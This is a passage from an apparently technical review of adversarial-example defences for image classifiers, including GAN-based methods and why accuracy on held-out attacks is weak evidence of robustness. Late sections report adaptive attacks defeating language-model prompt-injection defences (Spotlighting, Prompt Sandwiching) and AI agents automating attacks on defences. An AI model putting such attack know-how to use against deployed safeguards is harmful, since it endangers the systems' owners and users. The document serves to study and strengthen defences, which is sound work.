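The test attack was a single step of fixed L2 length along the gradient of the classifier's loss. It was closely related to the attack used in training, though not identical. The loss is −log F_y, so its gradient points in the opposite direction to Δ, the generator's input. The generator could therefore have reproduced the test attack by reversing and rescaling Δ.

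Lee and colleagues ran this attack both with full access to the trained classifier and by transferring examples from an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their classifier held up better than one trained on fast-gradient examples. But they tested only one-step attacks, which can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. In *ZK-GanDef*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) trained an MNIST classifier on FGSM examples and measured 98.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.7% under multi-step PGD with the same budget.

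The benefit on clean images is clearer. Training on the generator's attacks raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. These gains were larger than those from dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting. Training on PGD examples usually lowers clean accuracy, so the gains may also mean that the generator's attacks were mild.

### A discriminator that looks for perturbations

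GanDef keeps the discriminator and has no image generator. Liu and colleagues train the classifier C on clean and PGD images, while the discriminator D looks at the classifier's raw scores and guesses whether the image was perturbed. In simplified notation, the two networks play

$$\min_C \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(C) - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}(C, D)$$

The discriminator is trained to detect from the classifier's scores whether an image has been perturbed. The classifier is trained to label images correctly while making the discriminator less accurate, and γ sets the weight of the second objective. If the discriminator can't detect the perturbation from the scores, the classifier is presumably relying on features that the perturbation doesn't affect.

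Liu and colleagues prove that if both networks have unlimited capacity and the game reaches its ideal solution, the scores carry no information about whether the image was perturbed. The proof covers only the kinds of perturbation in the training data. Hiding the perturbation also doesn't guarantee that the image is classified correctly. An attack that made the classifier label every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3 could leave the overall mix of scores unchanged, so the discriminator would not detect it. The ordinary classification loss has to prevent such errors.

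The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for GanDef and two forms of ordinary adversarial training. All the test attacks had full access to the classifier and used the same norm and budget as training. BIM, the basic iterative method, is similar to PGD but has no random starting point.

| Attack | Trained on PGD images | Trained on PGD and clean images | GanDef |
|---|---|---|---|
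| None | 82.1% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| BIM | 49.2% | 44.4% | 46.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps (used in training) | 51.5% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.3% | 43.5% | 45.6% |

The middle column is the fairest baseline for measuring the discriminator's effect, because that classifier was trained on the same mix of images as GanDef. The discriminator added about two points under every attack. Leaving the clean images out of training added more and didn't require a second network. On MNIST, GanDef did slightly worse than both forms of adversarial training under all four attacks.

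A variant called GanDef-Comb keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to reject suspicious images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 rose to 73.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 64.0%. These figures count rejecting an attack as correct and rejecting a clean image as wrong, so a system that rejected everything would score 100% on attacks. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on the classifier but none that also target the discriminator. An attacker with full access could try to fool both.

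### Training on noise instead of attacks

ZK-GanDef makes a much stronger claim about unseen attacks. "ZK" stands for "zero knowledge", because the training includes no adversarial examples. It trains the classifier through the same game as GanDef, but with random Gaussian noise in place of PGD perturbations. This is also faster. On MNIST, a pass through the training data took 8.75 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for adversarial training with PGD.

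All the attacks in the next table had full access to the classifier. FGSM, BIM and PGD had L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack on ZK-GanDef | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.95% | 81.95% | 79.33% |
| FGSM | 98.97% | 70.19% | 60.91% |
| BIM | 98.89% | 64.97% | 46.27% |
| PGD | 98.71% | 63.34% | 54.85% |
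| DeepFool | 98.72% | 89.52% | 86.08% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.46% | 66.43% | 47.22% |

The DeepFool results aren't reliable evidence that the classifier resists attacks. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepFool's examples are easier to resist because its perturbations are smaller. But DeepFool is supposed to keep changing an image until its label changes. If it leaves 86% of the labels correct despite having full access to the classifier, it has mostly failed or stopped too soon, especially since PGD and BIM found many adversarial examples for the same classifier. DeepFool may also have corrected some of the classifier's mistakes, since moving a misclassified image to the nearest other class can give it the right label.

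The PGD results also need more testing, because there is reason to doubt that training on noise can replace training on attacks. In the weighted sum from the panda example, with 784 pixels and weights of size 0.1, an attack that moves every pixel by 0.3 shifts the sum by 23.5. The noise used to train ZK-GanDef has a large standard deviation, 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, but it would typically shift the sum by only 1.4 because most of the changes cancel out. Training on noise can make a classifier less sensitive in general, but the noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose.

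ZK-GanDef appeared to match PGD training on some tests. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 54.9% under PGD, compared with 51.5% for the PGD-trained classifier, but under BIM it was 46.3%, compared with 49.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, it was less accurate than the PGD-trained classifier under both attacks. A classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its lowest accuracy under any attack, so ZK-GanDef's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 46.3%, far below its 86% under DeepFool. Testing it on examples transferred from another network, or against PGD with an unlimited budget, would help show whether masked gradients account for some of the remaining accuracy.

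### The same attack with a larger budget

ATGAN reverses the roles in Lee and colleagues' design: PGD makes the attacks, and the generator cleans the images. As Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, the discriminator doubles as the classifier, and PGD attacks both networks together during training:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

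ATGAN is therefore a purifier, and it keeps its generator after training. Unlike APE-GAN, it trains on attacks against the complete system.

The tests used the same attack as the training, PGD in the L∞ norm with full access to the model, and changed only the perturbation budget. The next table compares ATGAN with ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, both trained with a budget of 0.30.

| Budget in the test | Adversarial training | ATGAN |
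|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85.7% | 98.3% |
| 0.30 (used in training) | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.45 | 5.0% | 95.2% |

The comparison that makes ATGAN seem to generalise far better is flawed. Every change allowed at 0.15 is also allowed at 0.30, so a classifier with at most 85.7% robust accuracy at 0.15 can't have 99.9% at 0.30. The attack at 0.30 must have missed many adversarial examples.

The step size may explain this. Wang and colleagues report a step size of 1 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A step that large always takes a pixel past the perturbation limit, so the projection moves it back to the edge of its permitted range. PGD would then generate only images in which nearly every pixel had changed as much as allowed, and the classifier could learn to handle those images without becoming robust to smaller changes.

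MNIST also makes large L∞ budgets look harder to defend against than they are. Most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A change of 0.45 leaves a black pixel below 0.5 and a white one above it, so rounding every pixel to black or white would restore most of the digit. A cleaning generator can learn to do something similar. Liu and colleagues give nearly the same explanation for ZK-GanDef's high accuracy on MNIST. Such rounding would do nothing against JSMA, which turns a few black pixels fully white.

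Results on colour images were mixed. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ATGAN trained and tested at 8/255 kept 68.0% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for adversarial training, and it kept 64.2% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. When the attack budget rose to 12/255, ATGAN kept 51.8% and adversarial training kept 40.3%. The comparison favours ATGAN somewhat, because the adversarially trained system was the same classifier without the extra generator network, but the 12/255 result is still real evidence of robustness to a larger budget.

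On CIFAR-10, ATGAN did best when trained with a budget of only 2/255. That version kept 67.8% accuracy at a test budget of 8/255, compared with 59.2% for a version trained at 6/255. It would be surprising if training on weaker attacks gave better protection against stronger ones, and the test attack had only seven steps. Wang and colleagues also ran a 1,000-step attack and an attack with no limit on the budget, but only on the version trained at 8/255. It passed both checks, with 56.0% accuracy after 1,000 steps and almost zero with no limit. But that version did worse than ordinary adversarial training at every test budget.

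The MNIST classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on pairs of generated digits also did well at a larger budget. The next table compares it with the PGD-trained classifier it started from and with one trained using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on a clean image and its attacked version. All three were trained with an L2 budget of 1.5 and tested against a 40-step PGD attack with full access to the classifier.

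| L2 budget in the test | PGD training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (used in training) | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The gain is large, and running PGD for 100 steps barely changed it. But the generated images played a small part in the training. In each of about ten rounds, the classifier took one small step based on 50 pairs, followed by five full passes of ordinary adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that each step moves the classifier out of a poor solution, letting further adversarial training find a better one. If so, a random step might work too. Comparing these steps with random ones, using the same amount of further training, would show how much the generator contributes.

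Adding more generated images did not help. When Ilyas and colleagues used too many, the classifier overfitted to flaws in those images, and its accuracy on real digits could fall to chance. Their generator was not a GAN and PGD was the only attack they used, so these results don't show that training with a GAN protects a classifier from other attacks.

### Changes to whole images

PGD and similar attacks add a faint pattern to an image but leave the scene itself unchanged. A classifier trained only on such patterns has no particular reason to resist a shift in colour or viewpoint. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, therefore use a GAN to change many aspects of an image at once. (They abbreviate their method to GAT, as Lee and colleagues do for the Generative Adversarial Trainer, but the two are quite different.)

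Their generator is StyleGAN, which builds an image in layers. Each layer takes "style" values, which control broad features, and "noise" values, which control fine detail. In pictures of bedrooms, for example, the top layers set the viewpoint, the middle layers choose the furniture, and the bottom layers set colours and materials. Poursaeed and colleagues start with a generated image and adjust its style values s, step by step, to mislead the classifier:

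$$s^{(k+1)} = s^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_s \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(s^{(k)}, n)),\, t\big)\Big)$$

Here n holds the noise values, which Poursaeed and colleagues adjust in the same way, and t is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. The method resembles an iterated FGSM attack, but it changes the generator's settings instead of the pixels. They alter different groups of layers separately to get varied examples, and keep only images that fool the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches may produce unrealistic pictures.

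This procedure doesn't limit how far the pixels can change, so the correct label might change too. To check, Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 altered images to three people. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the images with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered style, so nearly all the training examples were correctly labelled.

The classifier learned to sort photographs from LSUN, a large image collection, into ten kinds of scene. Poursaeed and colleagues then attacked it with PGD and three other methods: spatial attacks, which bend the image slightly; recolouring attacks, which change its colours; and perceptual attacks, which limit the change by a measure meant to match what people notice. The table compares it with classifiers that each trained on one of these attacks, marked with an asterisk.

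| Training | No attack | StyleGAN | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 89.5% | 78.4%* | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7%* | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0%* | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7%* | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1%* |

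This is much better evidence of generalisation than the other tests in this section, because the attacks make different kinds of change. The classifier trained with PGD was 17 points more accurate against PGD than the one trained with StyleGAN, but its accuracy fell to 5.1% under the spatial attack and 2.8% under the perceptual one. The classifier trained with StyleGAN would keep 28.9% accuracy even if an attacker could pick the most damaging of the four other attacks. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images than a classifier with ordinary training, which scored 88.9%.

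The closest competitor is perceptual adversarial training, which doesn't use a GAN. Poursaeed and colleagues report an average accuracy on unseen attacks of 42.1% for their StyleGAN classifier and 36.5% for perceptual training, but the averages cover different attacks. Only perceptual training's average includes the StyleGAN attack, on which it does badly. On the three attacks that neither classifier trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the StyleGAN classifier averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%.

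Most of the StyleGAN classifier's remaining lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. On those three attacks, it kept 52% of its clean accuracy and the perceptual classifier kept 59%. In this experiment, the GAN mainly helps by giving similar protection without the loss of accuracy on clean images. Higher attack budgets might also change the ranking, and the results don't include the budgets used.

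Earlier work with StyleGAN had a narrower aim. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) combined features of different images to produce realistic variations, such as a face with make-up or a different skin tone. Training on these variations cut a smile detector's error rate by 21%. According to Poursaeed and colleagues, the method improved accuracy only on clean images and required finding StyleGAN settings to match each training image, which is impractical for large datasets.

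In 2020, Lin, Lau and colleagues proposed Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, which trains a classifier on both changes to StyleGAN's settings and ordinary pixel attacks. They found that training only on the StyleGAN changes left the classifier open to norm-bounded attacks such as PGD. Training on both protected it from those attacks about as well as ordinary adversarial training, and better from some new ones, such as colour shifts and image filters. Poursaeed and colleagues' classifier, however, partly resisted PGD without training on it, perhaps because they also altered StyleGAN's noise values, which control the fine detail that PGD changes.

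### Why protection carries over between some attacks

Training on one attack probably protects against another when the changes seen in training cover most of those the other attack makes. In the table above, a classifier trained on PGD kept 37.9% accuracy under recolouring, but one trained on recolouring kept only 7.3% under PGD. A recolouring attack has to treat similar colours alike across the image, whereas PGD can change each pixel separately. PGD can therefore produce something close to a mild recolouring, but most PGD perturbations are not recolourings.

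By this reasoning, StyleGAN training generalises because StyleGAN's changes overlap with those made by several of the test attacks. Its bottom layers alter colours and its top layers alter the viewpoint, so the classifier had trained on changes somewhat like those made by recolouring and spatial attacks, though not on the attacks themselves. The classifier did best on those two attacks. It would be risky to expect similar results for a change that StyleGAN can't make, such as a printed sticker on an object.

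Overlap matters just as much for defences with mathematical guarantees. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a classifier with a certified defence, which guarantees a certain accuracy for L2 changes below a fixed size. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 21.7% on images with altered style. The guarantee still held, because it did not cover these changes.

### PGD in the generator's place

A wide range of changes is of little use if the attacker in training is too weak to find the damaging ones. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, deal with this by keeping the contest of a GAN but replacing the generator with PGD. (Their method is also known as GAT.) They train a separate detector h_k for each class k:

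$$\min_{h_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(h_k(x),\, 1\big)\Big]$$

The detector for 3s, for example, is trained to output 1 for real 3s and 0 for other digits. PGD alters the other digits to look as much like 3s as possible to the detector. PGD therefore acts as a GAN's generator, and the detector acts as the discriminator. The method is "asymmetrical" because PGD attacks only the images from other classes. The perturbation budget also stops PGD from turning every 8 into a perfect 3, which would leave the detector no difference to learn.

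Yin and colleagues use the detectors in two ways. In an "integrated" system, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects it. A "generative" system has no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

Their tests were stronger than those of most defences covered here. They attacked the classifier alone, the detectors alone, and both together with full access. Their first combined attack tended to get stuck, so they designed another that changes the image until the classifier misclassifies it, then raises the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes.

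This second attack still has a weakness, because it can raise the score of the wrong detector. If the classifier labels an altered 8 as a 3, only the detector for 3s decides whether to reject the image, but the attack may be raising the score of the detector for 5s. The attack's objective can then improve without the image getting any closer to fooling the system. An attack that chose one wrong class and optimised the image against both the classifier and that class's detector would avoid this.

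Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences, including this one, and attributed part of the problem to a loss that did not reliably measure the attack's success. With the system set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, their attack cut the integrated system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, and the generative system's from 55% to 37%. The generative system may have remained more robust because it doesn't depend on an ordinary classifier, which small changes fool easily. It kept some real robustness, but ordinary adversarial training with PGD did better and doesn't need to reject any images.

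Tramèr and colleagues also found that many other defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, because the model then never learns to resist them. Adding a detector or a discriminator can make the attack more likely to fail, because the system becomes harder to search. Even PGD needs careful settings. When Yin and colleagues trained their detectors with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors were not robust.

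## Why is accuracy on novel attacks weak evidence?

A defence can score well on attacks kept out of its training either because it is robust or because the attacks were too weak to find its adversarial examples. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, and researchers who retested published defences with stronger attacks have often found that the original attacks were too weak. A low score is stronger evidence that a defence fails, because a weak attack can't produce one.

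### Every score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is a minimum over every change the threat model allows, whereas an attack tries some of those changes and stops. Let S(x) be the set of images an attacker may make from x, and let a(x) be the image that attack a returns. Let c equal 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For N test images and a list of attacks that all stay within the budget,

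$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} c(x', y_i)}_{\text{robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{a}\, c(a(x_i), y_i)}_{\text{worst attack for each image}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c(a(x_i), y_i)}_{\text{worst single attack}}$$

Each step to the right restricts the attacker further. On the far left, the attacker can use any permitted image. In the middle, the attacker can only use images that the listed attacks produced, but can pick the best attack for each image. On the right, the attacker has to pick one attack and use it on every image. The average accuracy over the attacks is higher still, unless they all do equally well.

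An attack can test only a tiny fraction of the images its perturbation budget allows. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows roughly 10^3,780 different images. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts tests about 10,000 of them. Gradients make the search much more effective than these numbers suggest, but only if they point towards images that the model misclassifies.

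The inequality is guaranteed only for attacks that stay within the budget. If a listed attack uses a larger budget or another norm, accuracy against it is an upper bound on robust accuracy under that other threat model, and can be lower than robust accuracy under the original one.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Suppose five attacks each leave a classifier with 90% accuracy on 100 images, so each attack fools it on ten. If all five fool it on the same ten images, accuracy is still 90% against an attacker who can choose any of them for each image. If each attack fools it on a different ten, accuracy falls to 50%. If the successes overlap only by chance, accuracy is about 59% (0.9⁵). When a paper reports only the five separate scores, readers can't tell which of these is true.

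*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) scored real defences this way, using a combination of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual training loss and the other a new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help the attack.

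The table gives their results for three defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The first is PGD training, from Mądry and colleagues. The second is a form of adversarial training that Wang and Zhang proposed in 2019. The third, "k-winners-take-all", keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the scores change abruptly and the gradients useless.

| Accuracy left (%) | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | Average of the four | Worst attack for each image |
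|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 26.9 |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 43.0 | 18.5 |

The three defences have similar average accuracy, with Wang and Zhang's the highest. But when each image is scored on the attack that is most effective against it, PGD training is 17 percentage points more accurate than Wang and Zhang's defence. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy is 79.3% both under FAB and without an attack.

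In these cases, the figure in the last column is only slightly lower than the best single attack's score, so the attacks mostly succeed on the same images. Carlini and colleagues say that this is common, so real lists of attacks tend to be closer to the 90% end of the illustration than the 50% end. That is reassuring only if the list contains an attack that works. Without Square Attack, the k-winners-take-all figures could not have fallen below 18.5%, and the lowest single score would have been 32.3%.

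### Test images are a sample, but attacks are a choice

Elsewhere in machine learning, held-out data gives good estimates of accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 90% of 10,000 held-out photographs right will probably get about 90% of next month's photographs right too, provided they come from the same source. The sampling error is around 0.3 percentage points, and more test images would reduce it.

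Accuracy on held-out attacks doesn't support the same inference as accuracy on held-out data. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The loss on ordinary test data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so it can be too high or too low. The loss under a particular attack is a biased estimate of the loss under the worst permitted change, because it can only be too low. They call the gap between the two a model's "obscurity" to that attack. Testing on more images makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the obscurity.

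The attacks in a paper are also not a random sample of the attacks that a defence will face. They existed before the defence did, and their designers tuned them on older models. A later attacker can try many attacks on the defence and keep the one that works. As Carlini and colleagues describe, random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

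Song and colleagues argued in 2017 that adversarial examples mostly lie where a model of clean images assigns low probability, whichever attack produced them. The reasoning behind MagNet and Defense-GAN is similar. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector based on PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns every image a probability. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. They then changed the attack so that it also raised the image's probability, and the detector caught none. PixelCNN even assigned the new adversarial images higher probabilities than the originals. The 99.7% detection rate therefore applied only to PGD examples that were not optimised to have high probability.

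Testing a defence against many attacks doesn't necessarily make the evidence stronger. The denoiser HGD won a 2017 competition in which it did well against more than 100 attacks, none of which was designed to account for it. Uesato and colleagues later tested it on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and accuracy was 75% on examples made for the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD, a standard attack, through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

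### Many attacks, one gradient

None of the hundred attacks on HGD followed gradients through the denoiser, so they shared a weakness. A set of white-box attacks can also share a weakness. FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, so all three fail if that gradient is useless.

Croce and Hein show how this can happen by accident. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its gradient is

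$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z holds the raw scores. When the classifier is extremely confident, p_y is nearly 1 and every other p_i is nearly 0, so both terms almost vanish. Suppose the correct class leads by 120 points. The other classes then have probabilities below about 10^−52, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the computed gradient is exactly zero. Now divide all the scores by 100. The classifier makes the same decision on every image, so it is exactly as robust as before, but the lead is only 1.2 points and the gradient comes back.

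A defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had 81.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 79.7% under Croce and Hein's version of PGD with the usual loss. Each of the other three attacks in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 41% and 48%. When Croce and Hein ran standard PGD on the same model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and rescaling the model's scores alone made the attack much more effective. On another defence, their version of PGD left 89% accuracy with the usual loss and 0% with their new loss, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

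Testing a defence on more attacks adds evidence to the extent that those attacks could fail for different reasons, which a list of their names doesn't show. For example, a paper could have tested Atzmon and colleagues' model on FGSM, BIM, PGD and PGD with momentum, and reported high scores on four "unseen" attacks, but the last three scores would have been easy to predict from the first.

### What a pass adds

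Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of newly proposed defences are robust, that 95% of robust defences pass a test on held-out attacks, and that 80% of the others pass it too. The chance that a defence is robust, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 0.12$$

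Out of 1,000 such defences, 95 of the 100 robust ones pass the test, and so do 720 of the 900 that aren't robust. Passing therefore raises the chance that a defence is robust from 10% to only about 12%.

Suppose instead that only 10% of the non-robust defences pass an adaptive test. Then 95 robust defences pass along with 90 others, and the chance that a passing defence is robust rises to about 51%. Robust defences do equally well on both tests, so all of the improvement comes from failing more of the non-robust ones.

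The result depends on where one starts, so the next table repeats the calculation for more optimistic readers.

| Chance of being robust before the test | After passing held-out attacks | After passing the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% | 80% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |

Someone who already trusts a defence will still trust it after the held-out test, but hardly any of that trust comes from the test.

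Passing several held-out tests is stronger evidence than passing one only if the tests differ enough. Five passes would raise the chance that a defence is robust from 10% to 21% if non-robust defences passed or failed each test independently. If all five attacks follow the same useless gradient, the chance rises only to about 12%, roughly what one pass would give.

### The record of broken defences

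Defences that fail their designers' own tests are presumably seldom published, so nearly all published defences have passed some test, and the real pass rate is hard to know. The published record can show how many of these defences held up when others re-examined them, but that share depends on how the re-examiners chose which defences to test.

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete count. They examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof, plus one method for detecting adversarial examples that wasn't presented as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, survived. The sample is small and comes from a single year, but it wasn't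 chosen for looking easy to break.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a distinct idea. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They report every defence they selected, so they didn't drop any that resisted. All thirteen turned out weaker than claimed, and most gave no real benefit over an undefended or baseline model. Because they selected for variety, this result doesn't estimate the failure rate among all defences. It matters because the designers of nearly all thirteen had already tested them against adaptive attacks, which hardly any designers had done in 2017 and about a third had done by 2018.

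Reported accuracy holds up better in a broader sample. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, without adapting it, on 49 models with no random component, mostly from recent conference papers. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, but by more than ten percentage points for only 13. Many of the models used some form of adversarial training, which tends to hold up. Some designers didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, so the worst cases may be missing. Models with a random component did much worse: in seven of nine tests, covering three papers, accuracy was more than ten points below the reported figure. Defense-GAN is closer to this group because it uses random starting points.

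It also resembles the defences examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which run an optimisation for each input as it arrives. The study covered a representative variety of recent ones. None was significantly better than an ordinary fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying model.

In the same year, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, checked whether the attacks used to test thirteen published defences were strong enough. They altered each defence so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example, then reran the designers' original attack. Eleven of the thirteen attacks missed too many of these examples. One found only 4% of them, so a completely vulnerable model would have scored 96% against it. The defence originally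 tested with that attack had a reported accuracy of 60%, which fell to at most 1% after Zimmermann and colleagues corrected an error in the code and ran PGD for 75 steps instead of 20. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defences, so this doesn't show how common weak defences are, but it does show that most of the original tests were too weak to support the reported scores.

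Later counts are higher but less systematic. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, refer to more than thirty peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above fifty. Neither count shows what share of defences fail. Researchers don't usually consider breaking one more defence a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover several that share a flaw. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Many defences have probably never been retested, so the lack of a published attack on a defence is weak evidence that it works.

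*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a defence with a new approach also failed against an attack that used only existing techniques. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences failing against adaptive attacks. It names adversarial training as one defence that still holds up in tests, though not when the threat model changes.

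The same thing has happened outside image classification. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences for language models and found that none was robust, although most had stopped almost all attacks in their original tests. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but a search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds a similar fault in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptations recovered much more from most of them.

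### Real attackers may not know the defence

One objection is that adaptive tests assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker. Many real attackers don't know which defence a system uses, and some don't know that it has one.

Attackers may not need to know much about a defence to defeat it. Designers publish their methods and often their trained models, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues, attacks made using one small diffusion purifier also got past eight others. Attackers can also learn from a model's responses to queries. Some defences try to mislead them by altering the scores that the model returns. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that even the best of these defences fail once the attacker accounts for the alteration, which requires no access to gradients.

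Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions. A website's use of a GAN purifier fails the first, because the defender would have to build a new defence if the secret leaked.

Adapting an attack is also getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can, by giving them a defence's paper and code and asking for adversarial examples that defeat it. In the paper's first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the defences from real research code. In the final version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 37% for a group of agents together, and 87% for simplified defences written as exercises.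 Those were 2025 models, and some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen. *Claudini* (2026), which used an AI agent to invent attacks on language models, proposes that a new defence should at least survive such an agent.

### When held-out accuracy is informative

Accuracy on held-out attacks can be a good guide when nobody adapts to the defence. Sensor noise, bad weather and image compression don't respond to a defence. Neither does a perturbation that was finished before the defender chose a purifier, as with the protected photographs that smoothing filters cleaned easily. Some attackers don't adapt either. They run a downloaded tool against the undefended classifier, on many targets at once, and move on when it fails. Uesato and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of these tests, agree that HGD made real progress against attackers of this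 kind.

Here the right summary is average accuracy, weighted by how often each attack will occur. If nine out of ten attackers use FGSM against APE-GAN on MNIST and the tenth uses JSMA, the expected accuracy on attacked images is 93.6%, but it would be 61.4% if they all used JSMA. The difference comes entirely from the threat model, since the classifier and test results are the same in both cases.

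Average accuracy over a list of attacks is useful only if the list resembles the attacks the defence will face, and lists taken from research papers may not. The average can also go out of date. If a defence becomes common enough to be worth defeating, toolmakers have a reason to design attacks against it, and people who download their tools will then be using adaptive attacks without knowing it.

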